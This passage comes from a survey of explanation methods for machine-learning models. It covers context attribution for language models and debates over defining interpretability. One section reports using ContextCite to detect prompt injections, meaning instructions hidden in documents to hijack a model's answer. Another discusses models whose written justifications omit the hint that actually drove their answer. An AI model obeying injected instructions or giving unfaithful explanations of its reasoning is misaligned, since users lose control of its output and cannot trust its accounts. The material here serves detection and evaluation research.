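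An explanation can also count as informative while adding very little information. A tree with three levels of questions has at most eight endpoints. The prediction fixes one, leaving at most seven for fitting random labels, and a counterfactual fixes another, leaving at most six. This is informative under the definition, and so is a gradient that identifies a whole linear function. Günther and colleagues leave open how to measure the amount of information and how small β must be for a gradient to be useful in practice. They point out that some image classifiers have both high accuracy and low curvature, so limiting β does not necessarily make a model inaccurate.

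## Local explanations of language models, 2023 to 2026

LIME explains a numerical output, such as the probability a classifier assigns to a label. But a large language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by estimating how likely each possible next token is. A user might give the model a news article, ask a question about it, and want to know which sentences led to the answer. To use LIME's approach here, someone first has to choose a number to represent the answer and decide which parts of the prompt to delete.

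### What to measure and what to delete

The usual number is the probability that the model would write the same answer again. If C is the supplied text (the context), Q the question and R an answer made of the tokens r₁, r₂ and so on, this is a product with one factor per token:

$$p(R \mid C, Q) = \prod_i p(r_i \mid C, Q, r_1, \dots, r_{i-1})$$

The model can calculate the joint probability of an existing answer's tokens in one pass. This probability shrinks quickly as the answer gets longer, so 20 tokens with a probability of 0.8 each have a joint probability of about 1%. It also depends on the exact wording. If deleting a sentence from the input shifts probability from "The talks failed" to "Negotiations collapsed", the original answer becomes less likely even though the claim stays the same.

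The simplest way to score a part of the context is to delete it and record how far the logarithm of this probability falls. This method, called leave-one-out, takes one pass through the model for each part and one for the full context. Scoring each sentence of a 166-sentence Wikipedia article takes 167 passes, and scoring each word would take thousands.

*AttriBoT* (Liu, Kandpal and Raffel, 2024) speeds up leave-one-out scoring, which measures the effect of deleting each part of a text. It reuses calculations for the text before each deletion, which saves about half the computation. It also scores whole paragraphs first, then examines only the sentences in the highest-scoring ones, and it replaces the large model with a small one from the same family. Combinations of these methods could run 300 or more times faster while staying closer to the true leave-one-out scores than earlier methods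 did. Using the small model is the riskiest shortcut. Its scores correlated highly with those of a 70-billion-parameter model, but the two models may differ on the kind of strange answer someone wants to investigate.

### ContextCite

Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, adapted LIME to this problem. Their method works as follows:

1. Split the context into parts, usually sentences.
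2. Keep or delete each sentence with probability one half, and give the model the shortened context with the original question.
3. Record the probability p of the original answer and convert it to log(p/(1 − p)), which can take any value.
4. Repeat the second and third steps between 32 and 256 times.
5. Use the Lasso to fit a linear model that predicts the converted probability from which sentences were present. Its weights are the sentences' scores.

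The conversion in the third step prevents the surrogate from predicting an impossible probability, whereas LIME's surrogate predicted one for the empty text in the "not bad" example. ContextCite has no kernel width because it weights all the shortened contexts equally. Its surrogate therefore describes deletions of any size, although most of the shortened contexts lack about half the sentences, just as most of LIME's copies of an image lack about half its parts.

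Ordinary least squares could not determine 98 weights from 32 queries. The Lasso can estimate them if only a small number of sentences, k, affect the answer, because the number of queries it needs grows in proportion to k log d, where d is the total number of sentences. Going from 100 sentences to 200 therefore raises the number of queries needed by only 15%. In one example with 98 sentences, two appeared to be responsible for nearly all of the answer.

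Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on up to 1,000 examples from each of three collections: questions about Wikipedia articles, questions that require several documents, and news summaries. They used the open models Llama-3-8B and Phi-3-mini. In one test, they deleted the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how much less likely the answer became. In another, they checked whether the scores correctly ranked the effects of random deletions. With only 32 queries, ContextCite matched or beat scores based on gradients, on similarity of meaning, and on attention (the weights a model uses to combine information from different tokens). The sentences it identified were also more influential than those identified by KernelSHAP, especially with few queries. A smaller test on Llama-3-70B gave similar results.

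These tests measure fidelity directly by comparing the scores with what the model does after new deletions. Users can do the same by leaving a few shortened contexts out of the fit and testing the scores on them. Han and colleagues found that LIME's software lacked this check. The scores predicted the effects of deletions less well when the parts were single words, perhaps because an answer depends on many words, which also depend on one another.

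The method also takes about 32 times as much compute as generating the answer, although the queries can run in parallel and the same set can be used for every statement in the answer.

One use is to find prompt injections, instructions that an attacker hides in a document to take over the model's answer. The table shows how often ContextCite ranked the injected text first, or in the top three, when the attack had worked.

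| Model | Attack | Cases | Ranked first | In the top three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | Written by hand | 20 | 90% | 100% |
| Phi-3-mini | Strings of tokens found by a search program | 22 | 85% | 85% |
| Llama-3-8B | Strings found by a search program, placed around an instruction | 91 | 99% | 100% |

The first two samples are small. Every context also has a highest-scoring sentence, even if nobody has tampered with it, so a person still has to read what the method flags. In one of the failures, Phi-3-mini refused to summarise an article about a town, and ContextCite attributed the refusal to a sentence about a protester who had set himself on fire instead of to the injected text. This was arguably a success, because the model also refused without the injection.

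### Duplicate sources and chains of statements

Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect the linear surrogate to fail when several sources contain the same information. Suppose two sentences, A and B, state the same fact, and the answer has a probability of 0.95 if at least one is present and 0.05 if neither is. In log-odds, these probabilities are 2.94 and −2.94. Leave-one-out gives both sentences a score of zero, as in Štrumbelj and Kononenko's OR example. ContextCite, fitted to all four combinations without a Lasso penalty, gives each sentence a weight of 2.94. This is the average of its effect when the other sentence is missing (5.89) and when it is present (0).

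Both results are correct, but they are useful for different purposes. Someone who wants to shorten the prompt can safely delete either sentence, as leave-one-out indicates, but not both. Tracing the origin of a false claim requires finding both sentences. ContextCite's weights become less useful for this as duplicates accumulate, since each extra copy halves them. With five copies, each sentence gets a weight of about 0.37.

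ContextCite can also fail when one statement in an answer follows from the previous one. If a model writes "He was born in 1990. He is 34 years old.", the first sentence may come from the context, while the second follows from the first. ContextCite holds the first sentence fixed when it scores the second, so it may find no source for the age. The problem is larger for agents, systems in which a language model works through many steps and uses tools. *Tokengeist* (2026) addresses it by tracing an output to earlier messages and then tracing those messages in turn. This improved ContextCite's results on every measure for all the models tested, but each use of ContextCite took 64 passes over the conversation, so tracing five messages would take 320.

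### Interactions and longer prompts

As in the "not bad" example, adding a term for the pair makes the surrogate exact for the two duplicate sentences:

$$g = -2.94 + 5.89A + 5.89B - 5.89AB$$

The negative last term shows that the second copy adds nothing. Larger groups can also interact, but a context with 100 sentences has 161,700 groups of three, too many to fit one by one. *SPEX* (2025) presents a method that searches for the few interactions that matter and can handle about 1,000 parts. The method reproduced models' outputs up to 20% more faithfully than methods that score each part separately, but it needs about 20,000 queries for 100 parts.

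*ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number of queries about tenfold. Butler and colleagues noticed that when a large group of words interacts, smaller groups within it usually interact too. Decision trees are good at finding such patterns because they add one condition at a time. The team therefore fitted a series of trees to the model's outputs on masked inputs, with each tree correcting the errors of the earlier ones, and calculated the interactions from the trees. In tests with two Llama models and two smaller networks, this method was roughly 15% to 25% more faithful than a Lasso fit. It also kept improving as the number of queries rose, after the Lasso had stopped.

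They also report that SHAP values have a negative R² on such tasks, meaning they predict the effects of deletions worse than a constant would. This happens in the "not bad" example, where KernelSHAP's surrogate has a total squared error of 0.32 over the four texts. Always predicting the classifier's average output would give an error of only 0.25, so R² is −0.28.

The extra fidelity requires longer explanations. A ProxySPEX explanation needed about 200 terms to match the trees it was derived from, ten times the number of parameters that Lipton thought most people could work through. An explanation that long is more useful for finding which group of sentences to delete than for reading.

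In *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions*, Thies, Baniecki and colleagues (2026) also start from trees but can then correct for the difference between the trees and the real model. Their method had lower error than ProxySPEX across 54 data sets, some of which were text. The correction helps most for single parts of the input, and for pairs when there are few parts. For larger groups it can add more noise than it removes, so Thies and colleagues recommend it mainly for inputs with fewer than 30 parts.

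Long prompts remain expensive for all these methods. Liaw, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution*, estimate every leave-one-out score with a number of evaluations that does not grow with the length of the prompt. They replace deletion with a dial for each token, from 0 (fully present) to 1 (removed). The gradient at 0 gives the first-order effect of turning every dial at once. Random combinations of dials then provide estimates of the higher-order effects. For an error of order ε, the number of evaluations is proportional to

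$$\min\left(n,\; \frac{\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}}{\varepsilon}\right)$$

where n is the number of tokens. Cutting the error from 0.1 to 0.05 takes about 2.3 times as many evaluations while n is large, but doubling the prompt takes no more. Liaw and colleagues also proved that no method with the same kind of access can do substantially better. The guarantee requires the higher-order effects to shrink quickly, which they found to be consistent with measurements on a small model, Llama-3.2-1B. It also requires gradients, so the method is not model-agnostic, and it gives duplicate sentences the same scores near zero as ordinary leave-one-out.

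### Text with holes in it

Language models learn mostly from intact text, so a sentence with missing words may be unlike anything in their training. Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh (2024), in *Counterfactuals As a Means for Evaluating Faithfulness of Attribution Methods*, measured how often this happens with film-review sentences. They altered the tokens that an attribution method ranked highest, and counted the result as unusual if the model assigned it a lower probability than 99% of the original sentences. They tested three attribution methods on two versions of Gemma-2b, a small model from Google. One version was trained further to classify the reviews, and the other was trained to follow instructions in general.

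| Change to the chosen tokens | Unusual texts, version trained on the reviews | Unusual texts, general version |
|---|---|---|
| Delete them | 0.3–2.3% | 20–81% |
| Replace them with a placeholder | 0–1.8% | 93–100% |
| Switch off attention to them | 0–0.1% | 63–81% |
| Have another language model rewrite them | 0.4–2.0% | 1.3–10.9% |

The problem is severe for the general versions, which are the ones people mostly use. A word's score then combines the effect of losing its information with the model's reaction to broken text, and the two can't be told apart from the score alone. Methods that keep the words in place may have the same problem, since *Tokengeist* removes a source by switching off attention to it. However, the figures come from one small model and short sentences, and removing one sentence from an article usually leaves readable text.

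Removing a sentence can change the meaning of the remaining text, even if it is still readable. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example "John lives in Boston. Charlie lives in New York. He sometimes visits San Francisco." Removing the second sentence makes "he" refer to John instead of Charlie.

Whether unusual inputs are a fault in a local explanation depends on the question. If a search tool supplied ten documents and a user asks what the model would have answered without the third, the right test is to run the prompt with the other nine. But deleting a single word to find what it contributed to the meaning can leave a broken sentence, which is a poor substitute for one written without the word.

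In *LIME-LLM*, Mihaila, Sharma and colleagues (2026) use a language model to write fluent replacements for the words that LIME would delete. They fit LIME's linear surrogate to only 20 such texts, half meant to preserve the classifier's label and half meant to change it. They tested the method on 150 texts, using AUC to measure how well its word scores picked out the words that people had marked as important, where 0.5 is chance. On film reviews, the AUC was 0.681 for LIME-LLM and about 0.51 for LIME. On ungrammatical sentences, it was 0.598 for LIME-LLM and about 0.25 for LIME.

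A score of 0.25 is far below chance, and reversing LIME's ranking would have raised it to 0.75. The ranking therefore contained information about the important words, but LIME gave them the lowest scores, which the comparison counts as failure. An explanation can also agree with people without being faithful to the classifier. The fluent replacements add another risk, because the method preferentially masks words that already look important and then prompts the writing model for text that changes the label. The surrogate may give those words large weights because the writing model produced strong replacements, even if the classifier would have reacted equally to changes elsewhere.

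### Explanations that models write themselves

A user can also ask a language model why it gave an answer. Lipton would class the reply as a text explanation. His warning that explanations can be plausible but misleading applies especially here, because language models learn to write text that resembles human writing.

Citations are a short form of self-written explanation. Cohen-Wang and colleagues distinguish sources that support a statement from sources that caused the model to make it. For example, a model that learned the capital of France in training may cite a user-supplied article that supports its answer, even though it would give the same answer without the article. The citation helps readers check the answer but misleads them if they assume it shows where the answer came from. A source can also cause a statement without supporting it, as when a model misreads a sentence and makes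 a false claim.

Deleting part of a model's input can test the reasons it writes for its answer. As Kamahi and Yaghoobzadeh note, Atanasova and colleagues used edited inputs in 2023 to check whether written explanations matched models' decisions. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) turns the deletion test into a training task. In one example, a question about the first US president includes the words "Hint: B". The researchers remove the hint, ask the model the question again and record its new answer. A second model, the explainer, predicts from the original question whether removing the hint would change the answer and what the new answer would be. Training rewards predictions that match the recorded result.

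This provides a way to judge whether written explanations are correct, regardless of how convincing they sound. If a model justifies answer B with historical facts but switches to A when the hint is removed, its explanation left out a decisive cause. The test is less conclusive when removing a stated reason changes nothing, because the reason may have been irrelevant or another part of the prompt may have contained the same information, as with the duplicate sentences.

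A high score on this task would not by itself show that an explainer has access to how the model reached its answer. If deletions change the answer in 20% of cases, an explainer that always predicts "no change" is right 80% of the time. An explainer could also learn that hints usually matter, as an outside observer could. Comparing a model's predictions about itself with predictions about it from a different model trained on the same records would help show whether the first model has such access.

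### Inputs and internal computation

Suppose a prompt says in one sentence that Anna has three apples and in the next that she buys four more, and a model answers that she has seven. Deleting either sentence changes the answer, so ContextCite would give both high scores. The model might explain that it added three and four. But a model that did the addition and one that had memorised the sum could produce the same scores and the same explanation. An explainer that correctly predicted the effect of every deletion would not distinguish the two models either.

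Butler and colleagues accept this limit for their own method. They say it identifies which combinations of inputs matter, but not how the model computes with them. They also applied the method inside a model by switching off attention heads, the components that move information between positions in the text. In Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, interactions between heads in the same layer became more important in the deeper layers. Switching off a head can show that an answer depends on it, but finding out what the head calculates takes a different experiment.

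## Attempts to define interpretability, 2017 to 2026

Lipton asked everyone who claims interpretability to state which definition they are using. Since then, researchers have defined the term by an experiment, a decision or a mathematical condition, and a few have argued for dropping it. One way to compare these proposals is by whether they could settle a dispute about a particular explanation.

At its widest kernel, LIME's explanation of the review "not bad" gives "bad" a weight of zero. Two researchers might disagree about whether this explanation is correct. One calls it a failure because deleting "bad" halves the probability of "positive". The other calls it a success because the word's effects with and without "not" cancel out, so zero is the correct average. Because they agree about everything the classifier does, querying it further can't settle their disagreement.

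### Defining it by evaluation

Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017), in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, defined interpretability as "the ability to explain or to present in understandable terms to a human". The definition mostly replaces one undefined word with another, and their main contribution is a scheme for testing interpretability. They noted that researchers usually either showed that a system was useful in some application, or declared a class of models interpretable (such as linear models with few terms) and then looked for the most accurate model in it. Both approaches depended on researchers' intuitive judgement of what was interpretable.

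They proposed three levels of evaluation:

- Application-grounded: experts carry out the real task, such as diagnosing patients, and researchers measure whether the explanations help. Explanations written by people serve as a baseline.
- Human-grounded: people do a simpler task that keeps the essence of the real one. For example, they predict the model's output from an input and an explanation.
- Functionally grounded: nobody takes part, and researchers measure a formal proxy such as the number of nonzero weights.

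The 2016 LIME paper included a functionally grounded test, which counted how many of the words a classifier used appeared in LIME's explanations, and a human-grounded test, in which Mechanical Turk workers chose between two classifiers.

Doshi-Velez and Kim recommend proxies mainly for kinds of model that experiments with people have already validated. The "not bad" example shows how an unvalidated proxy can mislead. The table gives the outputs of LIME's surrogate at two kernel widths. A probability above 0.5 counts as positive.

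| Text | Classifier | Surrogate, wide kernel (a = 1) | Surrogate, narrow kernel (a = 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| "not bad" | 0.8, positive | 0.60, positive | 0.79, positive |
| "not" | 0.4, negative | 0.60, positive | 0.47, negative |
| "bad" | 0.1, negative | 0.30, negative | 0.17, negative |
| Neither word | 0.5, negative | 0.30, negative | −0.16, negative |

The wide kernel does better on two common proxies. Its explanation is simpler, with only one nonzero weight, and its total squared error over the four texts is 0.16, against 0.45 for the narrow kernel. But someone using it to predict the label of "not" would get the wrong answer, while the narrow kernel gives the right label for all four texts.

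The two researchers could therefore settle their dispute by agreeing on a task, such as predicting labels. But the scheme has no rule for what to conclude when different tests give different results. Hase and Bansal found that LIME helped students predict the output of an income model but found no clear benefit for a text model. Success in one such test shows that a method worked for a particular data set, task and group of users.

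To find regularities across these combinations, Doshi-Velez and Kim imagined a large table with real tasks as rows and explanation methods as columns. One cell might record how well a small decision tree helps doctors identify pneumonia in patients under 30. A program could then look for hidden factors that predict which methods suit which tasks, as recommendation software does with films and viewers. They guessed that the factors would include how much time users have and how expert they are.

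Every cell in that table requires an experiment in a real application. *Post-hoc Interpretability for Neural NLP* (2021), a survey of methods for language-processing networks, reports that researchers in that field rarely run such experiments because they take a long time and are specific to one application. It adds that even a proxy for fidelity can be very hard to construct for explanations that score input features, as LIME's do.

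### Defining it by purpose

*Explanations are a Means to an End* measures an explanation by how much it improves a stated decision. In one example, a doctor decides whether to take a biopsy. A biopsy scores 1 if the patient has the disease and 0 if not, and taking no biopsy scores a fixed amount in between, such as 0.5.

Suppose 40% of patients have the disease. A doctor who knows nothing else does best by taking no biopsies, for an average score of 0.5. Now suppose scans divide the patients into two equal groups, with disease rates of 70% and 10%. Taking biopsies only in the first group raises the average to (0.7 + 0.5)/2 = 0.6, so the information in the scans is worth 0.1.

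A program calculates the explanation from the model's inputs and prediction, so it adds no information about the patient beyond them. An ideal decision-maker who already had the inputs and prediction would gain nothing from it. The explanation can help only because people do not use all the information they have. The paper therefore distinguishes three quantities: the most anyone could gain from the case information, the part of this gain that people do not already achieve, and the improvement researchers observe when they give people the explanation.

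With real hospital records and X-rays, the greatest possible gain in the biopsy task was about 0.12, roughly a quarter of the score without any information. On their own, the outputs of LIME and SHAP were less informative for this decision than similar past cases, and all three were much less informative than the full records.

The paper's reanalysis of the deception experiment shows why the comparison group matters. When people judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive, LIME heatmaps, which highlight words, raised their accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13). Seeing similar reviews raised it by 8, and heatmaps that highlighted words at random raised it by 7 (3 to 10). The intervals for the two kinds of heatmap overlap, so most of LIME's apparent benefit may not have come from its weights. A definition by purpose would count the random heatmaps as successful explanations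 unless it also required an explanation to work better than a meaningless one.

With this approach, the researchers can settle the dispute about "not bad" once they name a purpose. An editor who wants to shorten the review without changing its label would delete "bad" because its weight is zero, but the label would then turn negative, so the explanation fails for that purpose. It succeeds for someone who wants the two words' Shapley values, because LIME's weights equal them at this kernel width.

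Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, tie explanations to questions instead of decisions. They argue that LIME reduces a function to a few numbers, given a distribution of inputs and the case to explain, just as a mean reduces a data set to one number. They say that such a statistic has an interpretation if it formalises an intuitive idea and the link between the two is clear. Counterfactuals meet this standard because they answer the question of what would have to change to get a different prediction. So do anchors, which express the idea that similar cases should get the same label.

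Bordt and colleagues argue that LIME, SHAP and other feature attribution methods are all meant to measure which features are important, but their results differ so widely that they cannot all formalise the same idea. They contrast this with computability, for which mathematicians in the 1930s proposed several definitions that turned out to be equivalent. Another way to justify a definition is to derive it from properties that everyone accepts. Lundberg and Lee's proof for SHAP takes this approach, but critics such as Kumar and colleagues dispute that the properties capture importance.

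The disagreement between methods shows that "importance" is too vague, but each method may still measure something more specific. For example, LIME's default coefficient for tabular data has a clear meaning as a difference between two averages, but labeling it "importance" causes confusion. Researchers could avoid much of this confusion by naming each number after what it measures.

Bordt and colleagues also doubt that benchmarks can define what an explanation means. Running the mean and the median on a collection of data sets would not show which is better, because they answer different questions. But people can still misunderstand a statistic that has an exact meaning. A p-value is the probability of results at least as extreme as those observed if the null hypothesis is true, and scientists often misread it as the probability that the null hypothesis is true. Testing people can show whether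 they understand what LIME's weights mean, but it cannot define that meaning.

### Doing without the term

The philosopher Maya Krishnan went further in *Against Interpretability* (2020). People ask for interpretable models because they worry about bias, errors and unjustified decisions, and she argued that they can address these problems without first defining interpretability.

Even some people who want to keep explanations lend this some support. Doshi-Velez and Kim noted that researchers had formalised fairness and privacy and then made good progress on both without any notion of interpretability. Bordt and colleagues advise anyone who wants to know whether a classifier is fair to calculate a fairness measure. They point out that an attribution of zero for a protected characteristic does not establish fairness. A readable model does not necessarily establish it either, because its curves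 show how a prediction would change with each feature but not whether the model would discriminate against a disadvantaged group in use.

Krishnan's argument is convincing for problems that someone can name in advance. Testing the newsgroup classifier on new web pages measured its weakness better than any explanation could. But people need a reason to suspect a weakness before they collect such data, and the pneumonia researchers were worried about faults that nobody had thought of. Doshi-Velez and Kim call this problem incompleteness. Nobody can list every way a complex system might fail, or every form of discrimination, but an explanation may reveal one that was missed. They agree that some systems need no explanation, either because errors have no serious consequences or because long experience has shown that the system works. Their examples include software for sorting post and for preventing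 aircraft collisions.

Justification is also harder to separate from explanation than bias or error is. A lender could prove that its model is equally accurate for every group and still owe a rejected applicant the reasons for the decision. The lender would need a procedure for choosing those reasons, and someone would have to judge whether the chosen reasons were correct. In the "not bad" dispute, the researchers could stop arguing about whether the explanation was interpretable, but they would still have to decide what they wanted to know.

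### Formal definitions

Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2025), in *Foundations of Interpretable Models*, proposed a mathematical definition. A model is interpretable to a user if the user, reasoning in their own terms, reaches the same result as the model for every input:

$$h(\tau(x)) = \tau(m(x)) \quad \text{for all } x$$

Here m is the model, h is the user's own way of reasoning, and τ translates the model's inputs and outputs into the user's vocabulary. The left side is the result the user works out from the translated input, and the right side is the translation of the model's output.

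As an invented example, take a lender that refuses an application when

$$2x_1 + x_2 + x_3 \ge 3$$

where x₁ is 1 for an applicant who has missed a payment, x₂ is 1 for high debt and x₃ is 1 for a short credit history. There are eight possible applicants. Three people try to predict the lender's decisions:

| How the user reasons | Correct predictions |
|---|---|
| Refuse anyone with a missed payment and at least one other problem | 8 of 8 |
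| Refuse anyone with at least two problems | 7 of 8 |
| Refuse anyone with a missed payment and at least one other problem, but mistake x₁ for debt and x₂ for missed payments | 6 of 8 |

The model is interpretable only to the first user. The second expects the lender to refuse someone with high debt and a short credit history but no missed payments, but the lender accepts that person. The third has the right rule but the wrong translation. Barbiero and colleagues would call the model partially interpretable to the second and third users, since they treat interpretability as a matter of degree.

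Unlike Lipton's simulatability, this definition does not depend on how the user gets the answer. Someone who had memorised all eight decisions would pass. Barbiero and colleagues accept that any function is therefore interpretable in principle, given a suitable user and translation. Checking is the practical difficulty, because each additional yes-or-no feature doubles the number of cases. An image of 100 black or white pixels has about 10³⁰ possible versions. (Barbiero and colleagues say this exceeds the number of atoms in the observable universe, which is in fact closer to 10⁸⁰, but it is still far too many to check.)

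Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), in *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, argue that predicting a model's outputs is necessary but not sufficient. A symmetry, in mathematics, is a change that leaves some structure intact, and they require four:

- The user can predict the model's outputs.
- The model works from a compact summary of the input that keeps everything relevant to the task.
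- The model's variables mean what the user's words mean. "Black" can become "noir" because both apply to the same objects, but it cannot become "un", the French for "one".
- The model has a form that the user can reason about.

The loan model meets most of these conditions for someone who can add three numbers. It is less clear whether it meets the compact summary condition, because the definition requires the summary to contain much less information than the input but does not say how much less. The model needs only three facts, so there may be nothing left to compress.

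To illustrate the last condition, Barbiero and colleagues describe a model that gives a high probability when exactly one of two inputs is on. A researcher who can use weighted sums and apply a correction when both inputs are on can reproduce the model, but a student who can use only weighted sums cannot, so it is interpretable only to the researcher. The "not bad" classifier has a similar interaction. No weighted sum matches its four probabilities, but LIME's narrow-kernel surrogate gets all four labels right. Whether the classifier is interpretable therefore also depends on whether the user has to predict probabilities or labels.

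The 2026 paper excludes LIME and other feature attributions because they work in the original input space and do not guarantee a compact summary of everything relevant. The first reason does not fit LIME's text version, which uses a short list of words instead of the model's own features. The second is correct, since those words may omit relevant information, but it applies to every LIME output and so cannot be used to tell good outputs from bad ones.

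The 2025 definition can settle the dispute if LIME's surrogate stands in for the user's reasoning. On the four texts, the narrow-kernel surrogate passes the test of predicting labels, while the wide-kernel surrogate fails on "not". This result favours the researcher who called the wide-kernel explanation a failure, but it assumes that predicting labels is what matters, which the other researcher never accepted.

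Barbiero and colleagues quote the opposing view from a 2023 textbook by Kevin Murphy, that no universal mathematical definition of interpretability exists or ever will. In 2025, they described their own definition as not universal. By 2026, they claimed that a definition could be universal if it mentions the user, because the same formula applies to everyone even though its verdicts differ from person to person.

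This only partly answers Murphy. The formula needs a description of how the user reasons, which the 2026 paper assumes someone has already provided. Finding out which kinds of model judges or nurses can reason about would take experiments with them, of the kind Doshi-Velez and Kim proposed. A mathematical definition can be precise, but it isn't enough to establish whether an explanation worked for a particular person.

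### How practitioners use the words

Dhaini, Müller and colleagues (2025), in *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing*, interviewed 15 people from companies and universities in nine countries who had worked on explaining language-processing systems. Seven considered "interpretability" and "explainability" interchangeable, and the other eight distinguished between them. Ten said that explainability concerns why a model gave a particular output, regardless of what happens inside it, and ten said that interpretability concerns the model's inner workings. At least two of the people who gave each definition must therefore have considered the words interchangeable.

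LIME provides explainability and not interpretability as the majority uses those terms, despite the word "Interpretable" in its name. *On the Semantic Interpretability of Artificial Intelligence Models* (Silva, Freitas and Handschuh, 2019) reports that Biran and Cotton had already argued in 2017 that a system can justify its outputs without being interpretable. Lipton, by contrast, had used "interpretability" for both.

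Eight of the 15 interviewees had used SHAP and seven had used LIME. Eleven said the methods they used did not meet their goals. They often complained that they had no agreed way to judge an explanation's quality or to compare explanations from different methods, and most wanted common definitions. The sample is small and probably not typical, since Dhaini and colleagues contacted 94 experts and only 14 expressed interest.

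Zhong (2026), in *GFGE*, identifies three incompatible ways the literature uses "interpretable" and "explainable". Some authors hold that a model must be interpretable before anyone can explain it, others hold that every explainable model is interpretable but not the reverse, and others treat the words as synonyms. Zhong proposes defining interpretability as the degree to which an observer can derive a meaningful understanding, and explainability as the capacity to construct and communicate an account that aims to make something understandable. Zhong states that these definitions are not measurement scales.

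The more practical part of Zhong's proposal is to record the sources, assumptions and limitations behind each claim in an explanation. For "not bad", the record could list the kernel width, and the two researchers would see that a different width gives "bad" a different weight. But as Zhong acknowledges, this record does not show that the explanation is faithful or that anyone has understood it.

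### The meaning of "mechanistic"

A similar dispute has arisen over mechanistic interpretability, the study of a neural network's internal computations. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes four meanings of the term in use. The last column applies each meaning to LIME.

| Meaning | What it covers | Does it include LIME? |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow technical | Research that identifies causal steps inside a network, between input and output | No |
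| Broad technical | Any research that describes a model's internals | No |
| Narrow cultural | Research from one community, which grew out of work on AI safety | No |
| Broad cultural | Any research on the interpretability of AI | Yes |

Chris Olah, then at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" and first used it publicly in 2020. He wanted to distinguish the analysis of circuits, groups of network components that together perform a task, from saliency methods, which many researchers had begun to distrust. The broadest current use of the term includes saliency methods.

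Saphra and Wiegreffe illustrate the narrow technical meaning with induction heads, attention heads that help a language model continue a repeating pattern. Given the text "ABABA", these heads find what followed an earlier "A", which leads the model to predict "B". Researchers can test this by interfering with the heads and checking whether the prediction changes. Some researchers want a stricter definition that requires explaining the whole causal path from input to output. Induction heads would not meet it, because they do not explain how the model recognises that the text repeats.

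Under the narrow cultural meaning, whether an experiment is mechanistic depends on who ran it, so there is nothing comparable to test. Saphra and Wiegreffe trace this meaning to the field's history. Language researchers had been studying the internals of neural networks since about 2016. A separate community moved from images to language in 2021, called its work mechanistic, and often repeated the earlier group's methods and debates. Saphra and Wiegreffe say that funding and social pressure now encourage the earlier group to adopt the label.

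The label "mechanistic interpretability" is still in use. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Batson and colleagues, 2025) has contributors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and several universities. Saphra herself contributed to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), which describes the state of mechanistic interpretability for AI safety.

Mechanistic researchers can inspect a network's internals, but they still face the older problem of what an explanation means. Barbiero and colleagues (2026) argue that mechanistic research has paid too little attention to whether the concepts it finds match human ones, and that it tends to produce more information than people can use. Bordt and colleagues see one real difference from LIME. LIME applies the same statistic to every function, while mechanistic researchers look for a statistic that reveals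 something about one particular network. They argue that with either approach, someone still has to say which concrete question the result answers.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* describes a test in which an auditor had to tell whether a network had been trained on data that included toxic comments or on data without them. The auditor was Qwen3-14B, a language model that stood in for a person. It could use features from a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into separate components. Three features contained nearly all the information the task required, but showing the auditor three features raised its accuracy by only two percentage points. Showing it five raised its accuracy by four points, still well short of what the information allowed.
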